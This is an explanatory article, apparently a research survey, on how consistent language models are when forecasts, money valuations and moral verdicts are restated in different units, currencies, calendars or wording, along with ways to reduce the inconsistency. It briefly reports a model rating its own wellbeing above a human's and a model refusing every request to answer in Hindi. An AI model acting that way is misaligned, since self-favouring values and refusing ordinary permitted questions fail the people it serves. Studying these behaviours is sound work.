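The total depends on how many tickets the trader buys, since a thousand of each would bring in $100. Paleka and colleagues limit it by imagining a market in which prices move against the trader. A trader who moves an event's price from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. Here the trader moves both prices to the same p, for a total profit of:

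2 log p − log 0.6 − log 0.5 if the bridge opens in time

2 log(1 − p) − log 0.4 − log 0.5 if it doesn't

Raising p increases the profit if the bridge opens and reduces it if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is therefore largest where the two are equal, at p ≈ 0.551, and it comes to about 0.0102, or one cent. For any two answers a and b, the same steps give:

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

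With 0.60 and 0.50, this is −2 log(√0.30 + √0.20), which is again about 0.0102. If the answers are equal, V is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V is at least 0.01, so the bridge forecasts only just qualify. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Answers of 3% and 10% score 0.022, about twice as much as answers of 50% and 60%, even though they are closer together. That seems right, because an insurer would have to charge over three times as much to cover a 10% risk as a 3% risk.

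### How often models broke the rule

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024, violated the paraphrase rule on 56% of pairs from the forecasting websites and 53% of pairs from the news. GPT-4o mini, answering without written reasoning, violated it on 27% of the news pairs, and GPT-4o, answering with written reasoning, on 37% of pairs about events up to 2028. All three models are now obsolete.

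These rates include ordinary variation in a model's answers to the same question. The cut-off of 0.01 excludes small differences, but it is the same for every model, and the researchers left measuring each model's variation to future work. Some of o1-mini's violations may have come from reasoning that differed from run to run, regardless of the wording.

Keeping to the paraphrase rule was only weakly related to accuracy. Accuracy was measured with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Across forecasters, violations of the paraphrase rule had a correlation of 0.57 with the Brier score on the website questions but only 0.13 on the news questions. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The weaker relationship for the paraphrase rule is not surprising,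 since a forecaster who always says 50% never violates it. Correcting a model's forecasts to remove arbitrage also didn't reliably make them more accurate.

### Tests from 2026

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran the closest test to a change of notation. They gave ten pairs of equivalent forecasting questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Qwen2.5 32B (2024). One pair restates a threshold. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures" by then. Gemma and Qwen moved the other way, from 20% to 10%.

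Three of the ten pairs restate a deadline, for example by changing "by June 30" to "before July 1". Filbry and colleagues don't report results for these three pairs separately. Each pair also changes other words, so even separate results would not isolate the effect of restating the deadline.

They also tested whether the models followed two rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a harder threshold should never get a higher probability than an easier one. When the questions came in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. When they came in the same conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 cases and Gemma in one. Separate conversations are closer to real use, because a user who writes Hijri dates and one who writes Gregorian dates don't share a chat.

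The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the effect of wording. Any difference counted as a violation, even 30% against 31%, and the models chose their words partly at random. Some pairs also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Gemini and Gemma gave blocking the lower probability, so they were inconsistent even allowing for the difference in meaning, but Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" were sensible.

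Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on forecasts of daily stock returns. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They measured the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. When two questions describe the same event, that profit is half the gap between the answers, or 5 cents in the bridge example.

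Each model answered 14 related questions about a stock's next daily return, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some newer models may have seen the outcomes in training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) goes further and proposes training models so that their answers allow no such profit.

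Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks had more effect. For example, adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the prompt made its forecasts significantly less coherent. Changing a unit also changes a number in the prompt, so a model that reacts to irrelevant numbers might react to that change too. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this, since none of their questions restate an event in another notation.

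### Would a change of notation matter more or less than a paraphrase?

Paraphrase tests could understate the effect of notation because they rarely require conversion. A model can usually recognize that "surpass $300 billion" and "exceed $300 billion" mean the same thing, but it has to calculate when 1 Muharram 1449 falls. The models tested on calendars were worse at converting future dates than past ones. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents, instructs them to do date calculations in code because mental arithmetic is unreliable, "calendar math above all".

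The prompts in the 2024 study may also have made the dates unusually easy to read. In the format shown in one appendix, every question has a separate field for its deadline, written as year, month and day. Another appendix lists only the title and the detailed criteria as visible to the model, so the model may not have seen this field. If a tester puts a Hijri date in the question but leaves a Gregorian date in the deadline field, a model that sees the field doesn't have to convert the date.

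Paraphrase tests could also overstate the effect. A paraphrase can change many words and sometimes the meaning, while changing 40 °C to 104 °F affects only a few characters, and anyone can check by arithmetic that the two are equal. Neither the 2024 study nor *From Prompts to Posteriors* subtracts the disagreement that occurs when the same prompt is repeated, which inflates their rates further. For a current model that can run code, switching between common units may have almost no effect. Unfamiliar calendars seem more likely to cause trouble, but this is an untested guess.

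### Restating deadlines

A tester must check that a question has only one deadline before restating it. One example question in the 2024 study is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria allow a landing on or before 31 December 2030. If the tester converted only one of these deadlines, the model could use either of two dates a year apart.

Quarters and fiscal years can restate a deadline without an unfamiliar calendar. For example, 31 March 2027 is also the end of the first quarter of 2027, the end of the second quarter of the US government's fiscal 2027, and the end of India's fiscal year 2026–27. A forecaster should give an event the same probability under all four descriptions of the deadline.

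The size of a change can help to show whether the model misread the date. *AlphaBet* gives a formula for events that happen at a steady average rate. If something has happened k times in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is:

1 − exp(−kt/n)

Suppose an event has happened 8 times in 16 years. On 5 December 2026, the chance that it happens again by 31 March 2027 is about 15%, and the chance that it happens by 30 June is about 25%. If the 31 March deadline is restated as the end of "the second quarter of fiscal 2027", a model that overlooks the word "fiscal" will take the deadline to be 30 June. A model whose forecast rises from 15% to 25% after the restatement has probably misread the deadline this way, and the tester can check by asking it in a new conversation when the quarter ends.

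Suppose the bridge has the same chance of opening each day until it opens, and a 60% chance of opening within the 183 days to the deadline. Misreading the Hijri date as one day earlier would lower that chance only to 59.8%, and misreading it as 30 days earlier would lower it to about 54%. To reach 50%, the model would have to place the deadline about 45 days too early. But a constant daily chance is a crude assumption. If the builders plan to open the bridge on the morning of 6 June, a one-day error could account for the whole change.

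### Restating thresholds

Temperature thresholds are easy to restate because every multiple of 5 °C is a whole number of degrees Fahrenheit. "Will the temperature reach 40 °C?" becomes "Will the temperature reach 104 °F?" Both versions have to use the same official reading, because rounding can change the answer. If the actual temperature is 103.6 °F (39.8 °C), a weather station that rounds to whole degrees Fahrenheit will report 104, which meets the threshold, while one that reports tenths of a degree Celsius will report 39.8, which doesn't.

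Converting between barrels and tonnes of oil is harder, because a barrel is a volume of about 159 litres and a tonne is a mass. A million barrels weigh about 135,000 tonnes at a density of 0.85 kg per litre, but about 151,000 tonnes at 0.95, the density of a heavy crude. "Will exports reach a million barrels a day?" therefore has no exact equivalent in tonnes unless the question fixes a conversion factor, such as 7.4 barrels per tonne.

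A tester can avoid odd-looking converted numbers like 37.8 °C by mixing units in a series of thresholds. Suppose the tester asks how likely tomorrow's temperature is to reach 100 °F, 40 °C and 110 °F. In Fahrenheit these are 100, 104 and 110, so the probabilities must not rise from one to the next. Answers of 30%, 45% and 10% would be inconsistent. The test also detects a model that gives every threshold the same probability, if the thresholds are far enough apart that the answers should differ.

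The tester also needs a series in a single unit for comparison, because models can give inconsistent forecasts even when the notation stays the same. Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

### Numerical forecasts

Some forecasts are quantities instead of probabilities. A forecaster can express uncertainty about a quantity with *quantiles*. The 10% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks has a 10% chance of being too high, and the 50% quantile is the median. Like medians, and unlike means, the other quantiles convert exactly between units. From Celsius to Fahrenheit, the rule for the quantile at any level τ is:

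Q in °F (τ) = 1.8 × Q in °C (τ) + 32

If a model's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for tomorrow's high are 20, 25 and 31 °C, its answers in Fahrenheit should be 68, 77 and 87.8 °F. The gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles converts without the 32-degree offset, so 11 °C becomes 19.8 °F.

Restating a forecast in reciprocal units reverses the order of its quantiles. For example, if the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for an exchange rate are 140, 150 and 160 yen to the dollar, the same values are 0.714, 0.667 and 0.625 in dollars per 100 yen. The old 10% quantile becomes the new 90% quantile, so a tester who compares the two 10% quantiles will wrongly conclude that the forecasts are inconsistent.

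Models tend to round, so small gaps are to be expected. To judge whether a gap matters, a tester can convert the answer back and divide the gap by the width of the original range, which gives the same ratio in either unit. For example, if the model's median is 25 °C in Celsius and 79 °F in Fahrenheit, the second answer converts to 26.1 °C. The gap is 1.1 °C, a tenth of the 11-degree Celsius range.

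The choice of unit also affects some accuracy scores. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists *pinball loss* as a common score for quantiles. For a median forecast, the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast is 25 °C and the outcome is 27 °C, the loss is 1. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 77 and 80.6, so the loss is 1.8. A model would look worse in Fahrenheit even if its forecasts were identical, unless the tester converted them to one unit before scoring. Brier scores don't have this problem, because a probability has no unit.

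## Do moral judgments and money valuations change with currency and numbers?

A tester can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but can't look up what a harbour view is worth or whether a broken promise was excusable. The tester can still check whether an AI's judgments are consistent, and at least one study has done this for money valuations across two currencies.

### Hotel rooms in two currencies

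In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Each of the 240 questions described two rooms with different features and prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and the model had to reply A or B. The features came from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of what guests would pay at a Hong Kong hotel.

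No single choice reveals what a feature is worth to the model, so the researchers fitted a formula to all 240. In simplified form, each room gets a score:

score = b₁ × (harbour view) + b₂ × (club access) + … − c × price

The chance that the model picks room A is e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)). Once the weights fit the choices, the model's *willingness to pay* for a feature is the feature's weight divided by the weight on price. If club access adds 1.7 to the score and every HK$1,000 in price subtracts 2, access is worth HK$850.

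The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars. Each model has two figures because Reusens and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping rooms A and B the second time.

| Feature | Hotel guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264, 241 | 116, 365 | 511, 193 |
| Club access | 437 | 849, 725 | 1,349, 1,473 | 1,874, 1,529 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439, 403 | 712, 747 | 1,616, 1,234 |

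They then repeated the test in US dollars, converting at US$0.13 per Hong Kong dollar, so the prices ran from US$208 to US$416. The choices should stay the same, and the willingness to pay should convert at the same rate, so HK$849 for the club should become about US$110.

Reusens and colleagues converted the new valuations back to Hong Kong dollars and judged the models "rather robust" to the change, with two main exceptions. GPT-4o valued club access more highly when prices were in US dollars, and Llama appeared to prefer lower floors to higher ones in one of its two runs.

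The result is good evidence against gross reading errors. A model that misread US$208 as HK$208 would have treated every room as cheap and chosen to pay much more for extras. Its valuation of the club, converted back to Hong Kong dollars, would have risen from about HK$850 to about HK$6,500. The result is weaker evidence against small shifts, because the researchers compared average valuations, which can hide individual choices that changed in opposite directions. The models' valuations were also noisy to begin with. Swapping the order of the rooms alone tripled GPT-4o's valuation of the view.

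Other changes to the prompt affected the valuations more than the currency did. Cutting the description of the club to a bare mention roughly halved the value all three models gave it. Adding a sentence or two about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value Gemini gave the view and more than quadrupled the value the other two gave it.

The currency may also have indicated the room's location. The prompt template never names Hong Kong, so a price in Hong Kong dollars is the main clue to which harbour the room overlooks. If a model put a higher price on the view in one currency, the implied location might justify the difference. Naming the city in both versions would remove this ambiguity.

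The finding covers only models whose choices made sense to begin with. Reusens and colleagues excluded four smaller models, which tended to pick whichever room came first or seemed to prefer higher prices.

In 1997 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky and the economist Peter Diamond described *money illusion*, people's tendency to think of money in terms of its face value instead of what it can buy. In one of their questions, Ann and Barbara both start on $30,000 a year. Ann gets a 2% raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise when inflation is 4%. Most people said Ann was doing better economically, but most of those asked about happiness expected Barbara to be happier.

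A model with a similar illusion about currencies would give less weight to price when prices are in US dollars, because a gap of HK$400 becomes only $52, so all its valuations would rise. GPT-4o's valuation of the club rose, but valuations of the view became less extreme, so the hotel study shows no consistent increase.

### The price of an hour's wait

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, found much larger differences when they changed the language. They told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as a delayed appointment. They offered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and defined a model's price as the amount it would accept half the time.

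These are the prices, in euros, for waiting an extra 60 minutes:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

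Cedro and colleagues report increases of up to a hundredfold. Llama's increase in Chinese is more than a thousandfold, but its answers arguably no longer reflect a price, since it rejected €1,000 for an hour's wait. The cost of living doesn't explain the pattern, because the Chinese prompts produced some of the highest prices.

The researchers tried ten variations of the prompt, including the three languages, but didn't vary the currency, so these results don't show its effect. Chinese speakers normally think in yuan, so an offer in euros may have seemed odd in the Chinese prompt. Repeating the test with both languages and both currencies would separate the effect of language from that of currency.

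One of their side results does bear on notation. Some models turned down rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting similar amounts. This was clearest for DeepSeek with the delayed appointment and for Llama with a delayed food delivery. An hour's wait is no reason to prefer €9.50 to €10, so the models must have been reacting to how the amounts were written, possibly to the words "0 cents", since the prompts give each reward as a number of euros and a number of cents. At $1.10 to the euro, €10 becomes $11, and a model with this quirk might accept the offer in dollars after refusing it in euros. Asking the models to reason in writing first greatly reduced the problem.

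### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known attempt to put numbers on what models value is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which the model would prefer. From many such choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a score for how much the model values it. Each score has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is:

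P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large gap gives almost 0% or 100%.

To compare goods, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in some country. They fitted a curve to the scores for different amounts:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If N units of X and M units of Y have the same utility, that is the model's exchange rate between them. When two goods have the same slope a, the rate is:

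M / N = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Restating the units would be a strict test of these rates, because the formula fixes exactly how the curve should change. Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in full health. Suppose a tester writes the same amounts in months. Every N becomes 12 times as large, and the curve for a model that understands the units becomes:

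U(N) = a · ln N + (b − a · ln 12)

The slope should stay the same and the constant should fall by a · ln 12, or about 2.5a. If the constant doesn't fall, the model is treating a month as if it were a year, and any exchange rate against a good still measured in years is off by a factor of 12. If the constant falls by some other amount, the rate depends partly on the unit.

A number of lives can be written in different ways, even though lives have no smaller unit. "100,000 people", "1 lakh people" and "१,००,००० people" should all get the same utility, so neither a nor b should change.

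Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results held when they translated the questions into six languages, altered the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. The researchers did not change units or currencies.

GPT-4o was also fairly stable across languages in the study by Cedro and colleagues, so the two studies' findings on language are easier to reconcile than they may look. The price GPT-4o put on an hour's wait never much more than doubled, and the largest swings came from Llama and Mixtral.

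The exchange rates can also be far off even when the correlation is strong, because the formula turns small differences in utility into large ratios. The utilities run from about −3 to 3. If a is 0.5, a shift of only 0.35 in one good's constant doubles its exchange rate but would barely change a correlation across hundreds of outcomes. The tenfold gap between American and Japanese lives corresponds to a difference of 2.3a, or 1.15 in this example.

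#### Delays and dates

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models weigh money now against money later. They offered a choice between $1,000 immediately and some other sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply over short delays and flattens over long ones. Human choices tend to follow the same shape.

Daniel Read and colleagues reported in 2005 that people are more patient when a delay is written as a date, such as 17 October, than as the equivalent length of time, such as six months. They called this the *date/delay effect*. Mazeika and colleagues gave every delay in months, so their curves can't show whether models do the same. A tester could change "in 12 months" to "on 5 December 2027", as long as both versions of the prompt give today's date as 5 December 2026. Otherwise, the version with the date doesn't specify how long the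 delay is, and the two questions aren't equivalent.

### Is there one dollar value to convert?

Testing a valuation in two currencies seems to assume that the model has a stable valuation in one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways, always in US dollars. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the user to find both equally appealing.

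The prices of two options and the most a user would pay for each determine how much more the preferred option could cost before the user stopped preferring it. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $360. Flight A costs $100 less than the user would pay and flight B costs $140 less, so B could cost $40 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's answer is "$10" when asked directly how much more B could cost, no single set of dollar values fits all of its answers.

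Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation can't explain much of the disagreement. All six models failed the test overall. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. The hotel questions had a different structure, so hotels may not be harder in themselves. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

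A currency test therefore has to use the same kind of question in both currencies. The size of any difference also matters. If a model's valuation of a hotel room differed by 5% between dollars and yen, that would be a failure of equivariance, but the difference would be much smaller than the one caused by asking the question in a different way.

### Moral verdicts and wording

Research on AI moral verdicts has mostly tested changes in wording. The largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault in the rewritten versions.

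Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. Adding a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", flipped 10.8%. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. Verdicts flipped most often when the models had originally blamed nobody, at 54%, compared with 9% when they had blamed only the other person.

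Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, which they put at 8.3%. That figure counts every dilemma on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict. Two single runs would disagree only about two-thirds as often, or 5.5% of the time. For GPT-4.1, two runs would disagree about 2.6% of the time, but small edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, so the edits probably had some effect beyond ordinary inconsistency.

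Changing the instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 23% of verdicts on the original dilemmas, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, flipped a similar share. In a follow-up with four models that reason at length, 19% of verdicts still flipped.

Changing 5 km to 3.1 miles in one of these dilemmas would be more like a small edit than a change of viewpoint, which suggests it would rarely flip the model's judgment. But none of the small edits required the model to convert anything.

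*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of the word "not". It gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal for each. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Some prompts propose that he should rob it and others that he should not, so a model that agrees with the first proposal should disagree with the second.

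The four smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly disagreed with whatever they were shown. They agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. If disagreeing with "should not" counts as support for the action, their support rose from 24% with the "should" wording to 77% with the "should not" wording. Support rose from 25% to 34% for the US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for the Chinese group.

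That way of counting exaggerates the problem, as Elkins and Chun show. Someone can reject "he should not" because they think the action is permissible, or because they reject the question. When people read a sample of the replies, they found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not endorsements. In some, the model's reasoning opposed the action that its one-word answer seemed to support. A notation test that collects only "yes" or "no" could have the same problem, although the wording of the proposal would at least be the same in both versions.

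The smallest study, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), reports the most striking figure, with contradictions in up to 78% of pairs of responses. The researchers wrote 36 prompts about four scenarios, gave them to three small open models and translated the replies into formal logic to look for conflicts. The 78% is seven of nine pairs, all about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. Across all four scenarios, the rate for prompts that appealed to duties and rules was 25%.

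The prompts in each set also differ in more than style. One includes the argument that lying to the mother violates a duty to tell the truth, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Another includes the argument that telling her the truth puts a rule above protecting her, followed by the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues show that small models reason differently when given different arguments, but not that they contradict themselves about the same question.

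### A direct test of moral verdicts

None of these three studies restates an age, a sum, a distance or a number of casualties, so they give no flip rate for notation. The test itself would be simple. A tester needs a story in which the quantity matters morally and the verdict isn't obvious, because the fragile verdicts are the ones most likely to reveal a shift. For example:

> Omar's grandmother asked him to visit her on her birthday. She lives 800 m away. He was tired after work and stayed at home. Did Omar act wrongly? Answer yes or no.

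The restatement changes only the distance:

> Omar's grandmother asked him to visit her on her birthday. She lives 0.8 km away. He was tired after work and stayed at home. Did Omar act wrongly? Answer yes or no.

The conversion is exact, and both versions look natural to anyone who uses the metric system, so the unit gives no hint about where Omar lives. A companion question puts the grandmother 800 km away, using the digits of the first version and the unit of the second. Most people would judge Omar far less harshly in that case. If a model gives all three versions the same verdict, the distance isn't affecting its judgment.

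The tester would give the model each version many times, in separate conversations, and do the same with a paraphrase that keeps "800 m". Suppose the model answers "yes" 45% of the time for 800 m, 47% for the paraphrase and 70% for 0.8 km. If it also answers "800" whenever a separate prompt asks how many metres away the grandmother lives, it probably isn't misreading the distance. Its judgments of Omar would then seem harsher when the distance is in kilometres, perhaps because the smaller number makes the trip seem shorter. A result from one story could be due to chance, so the tester would need a few hundred stories, with ages, weights and numbers of casualties as well as distances.

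If a story involves money, such as an unpaid loan, both versions should also say where the people live and give the exchange rate.

The language has to stay the same too, because changing it can change a model's value judgments. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a post on an online forum, reports a small test in which four models from 2026 scored social topics from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 generally gave homosexuality and abortion lower scores in Arabic than in other languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer in Hindi all 20 times.

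## What makes a model's answers depend less on notation?

A company that runs a chatbot can't choose how its users write quantities, but it can rewrite the question, give the model tools or examples, combine the answers to several versions of the question, or retrain the model. Researchers have tried all of these, though mostly on conversion, arithmetic or general changes of wording.

### Rewriting the question first

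*Canonicalization* means rewriting every input into one standard notation before the model judges it. For a question about arsenic in drinking water, a program would do the following:

1. Find every concentration in the question, including any limit.
2. Convert them all to µg/L.
3. Give the model the rewritten question.
4. Convert any concentration in the model's answer back to the user's unit.

Someone who types 0.012 mg/L, 0,012 mg/L or १२ µg/L then gets the same answer as someone who types 12 µg/L, because the model receives the same text each time. In symbols, let c be the rewriting program. It turns a question and its restatement into the same text, so c(g·x) = c(x), and therefore:

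f(c(g·x)) = f(c(x))

This holds for any model f, however sensitive it is to notation, apart from the variation between repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on the gain and loss wordings in FrameBench-HPS, replacing both with one sentence that gave both probabilities, such as 60% for a positive outcome and 40% for no positive outcome. Across 32 scenarios with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommendations differed between the gain and loss versions 34.2% of the time before the rewriting and 6.7% after it. Loss wording had raised the risk score by an average of 0.36 points, and the rewriting almost eliminated that difference.

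The remaining 6.7% is variation between runs, not an effect of wording. Once both versions contain the same sentence, they are the same prompt, and two runs of one prompt had already disagreed 7.1% of the time before the rewriting. The experiment therefore confirms what follows from the algebra, but it doesn't test the hard part, converting a user's own words into the standard sentence. The researchers could skip that step because they had filled in the probabilities themselves.

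They also tried keeping the wording unchanged and adding an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the question sounded positive or negative, but recommendations still differed 22.8% of the time. Instructions of this kind can also make answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to reduce bias on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts made the models much less likely to favour whichever option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on problems designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

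Outside an experiment, the rewriting program has to interpret the original quantity, and it can misread the same notations that a model can. For example, it might convert a German laboratory's 1.250 µg/L to 1.25 instead of 1,250. The model would then receive a clearly written but wrong number, without the original text that might have shown the laboratory was German. When a number or date has two plausible readings, the program should ask the user which one they meant.

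Rewriting can also delete useful information. If the program converts every price to dollars, a question about a refund for a ¥30,000 jacket loses its best clue that Japanese law applies. The program could add a note that the user gave the price in yen, but then the yen and dollar versions would differ again. That difference is appropriate for the refund question but not for most others.

The natural choice for the standard notation is the one in which the model is most accurate, such as dollars for GDP. For comparisons, the reading and the limit should share a unit, so that the separate number and unit cues that Sasaki and colleagues found can't conflict.

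Answers that no longer depend on notation can still be wrong. If a model understates the danger of arsenic when levels are given in µg/L and gives more cautious advice when they are in mg/L, converting every level to µg/L gives everyone the worse advice. Zhang and colleagues warn that, with their own method too, advice can be stable and still inappropriate.

### Calendar tools

Date questions often need a calculation as well as a conversion, so a fixed rewriting program isn't enough. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new program for each question. Their *Time Agent* works in three steps:

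1. GPT-4o gets the question, a description of a calendar tool and a few examples, and writes a short piece of code.
2. A computer runs the code.
3. GPT-4o gets the result and writes the answer.

The tool takes a date in one calendar, or the name of a festival and a year, and returns the same day in all six calendars. To find the Hijri date ten days before 1 July 2060, the code subtracts ten days and looks up 21 June, so GPT-4o doesn't need the length of any Hijri month.

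The agent got 95.3% of the *SPAN* questions right, compared with 59.3% for o1, which wrote far more text to reach its answers. GPT-4o with Bing search got 43.7%, on average less than one point better than GPT-4o alone. Most of the agent's errors came from code that failed to run or contained a small logical mistake.

The same calendar tool produced the answer key, so an error in the tool could never lower the agent's score. The 95.3% measures how often GPT-4o wrote the right code and reported the result correctly. A Saudi user who needs the official date could still get one that is a day off, because the tool uses the arithmetic version of the Hijri calendar.

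A conversion tool may not remove a judgment shift either. Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease that ends on 1 Muharram 1449 leaves enough time to find a new flat. The tool converts the date to 6 June 2027, but the Hijri date is still in the conversation when the model answers. If Hijri dates make the model more cautious, it may still be more cautious after the conversion. Deleting the original date after converting it would prevent this, and would make the tool a form of canonicalization.

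### Digit lists and worked examples

Reddy and colleagues got their best results in other numeral scripts by listing in the prompt which digit corresponds to which, for example that १ is 1 and २ is 2. In their regression, this prompt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 (e^0.581) compared with an English prompt. If a model has a 55% chance of solving a problem in Devanagari, this prompt would raise the chance to 69%, still well below the 90% chance in Western digits.

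Some of that gain comes from the prompt's language. The researchers wrote the prompt with the list in a language that uses the script, such as Hindi for Devanagari, and changing the language alone multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The list accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

An ordinary program could convert numerals better than a prompt could, by swapping the digits before the model sees them and changing the answer back. Chinese numerals would need more than a digit-for-digit swap.

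Two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60% for number formats such as 922.436,38. Reddy and colleagues report that telling the model which marks separate decimals and thousands made almost no difference. Their regression is less clear, but it appears to compare every prompt with one that accepts answers in any format. If so, naming the marks doubled the odds of a correct answer in the required format, and the worked examples multiplied those odds by about 12.

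The examples probably help mostly with formatting the answer as required, so they may do little for a user who only wants to know whether 4.359 is over a limit.

### Writing out the conversion

Bui and colleagues tested two ways of getting models to write out the conversion. In the first, they used three successive questions to ask for the fact in the model's usual unit, the conversion rate, and the result of applying it. In the second, they added "Explain first. Be short." to the original question.

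The table shows how far the average score in other units was above or below the score for a direct answer in the default unit. The large models have 70 billion parameters or more, and the small ones have 7 to 32 billion.

| Default unit | Large models, direct | Large models, explaining first | Small models, direct | Small models, explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | −72% | +1% | −77% | −44% |
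| Kilogram | −59% | −8% | −33% | −14% |
| Pound | −29% | −9% | −34% | −33% |
| Kilometre | −58% | −4% | −64% | −42% |
| Mile | −73% | −8% | −74% | −50% |

For the large models, explaining first closed the currency gap and most of the gap for weights and distances. Small models improved much less, perhaps because they knew fewer of the conversion rates or made more arithmetic mistakes. Asking in sequence gave similar results for the large models.

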